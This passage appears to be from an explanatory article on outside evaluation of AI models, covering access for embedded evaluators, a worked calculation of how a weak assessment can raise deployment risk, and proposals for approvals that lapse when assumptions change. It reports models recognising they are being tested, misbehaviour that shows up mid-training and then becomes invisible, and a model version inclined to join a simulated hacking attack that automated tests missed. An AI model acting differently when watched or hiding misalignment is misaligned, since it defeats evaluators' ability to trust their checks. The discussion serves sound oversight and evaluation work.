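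Even with better access, outside assessors still need good tests. Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a version of its model called "Hacker-Opus", although that version showed a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, however much access assessors have. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 explicitly recognised tests rose from 2% to over 20% during its training.

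Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded evaluators have one advantage because they can examine versions of a model saved during training. These can reveal bad behaviour that sometimes appears partway through training and then becomes invisible in the finished model.

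### When approval makes things worse

A weak assessment can increase risk if people become less careful after a model passes. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. Without assessments, a developer releases every model cautiously to a few customers, and a dangerous one causes serious harm 10% of the time. The risk from a new model is then

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

Now suppose an assessor checks each model, and catches half of the dangerous ones. The developer shelves those and releases all the others to everyone. A dangerous model that slips through now causes serious harm 50% of the time, because far more people can use it. The risk is

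0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

The assessment has more than doubled the risk. With such a broad release, the assessor would have to catch over 80% of the dangerous models to bring the risk below 2%. But if the developer stayed as cautious as before, the assessor that catches only half would cut the risk to 1%.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an assessor might approve the hacking model only for a small group of customers and only with its current tools. The developer would then have to return to the assessor before releasing the model to everyone or letting it use new software.
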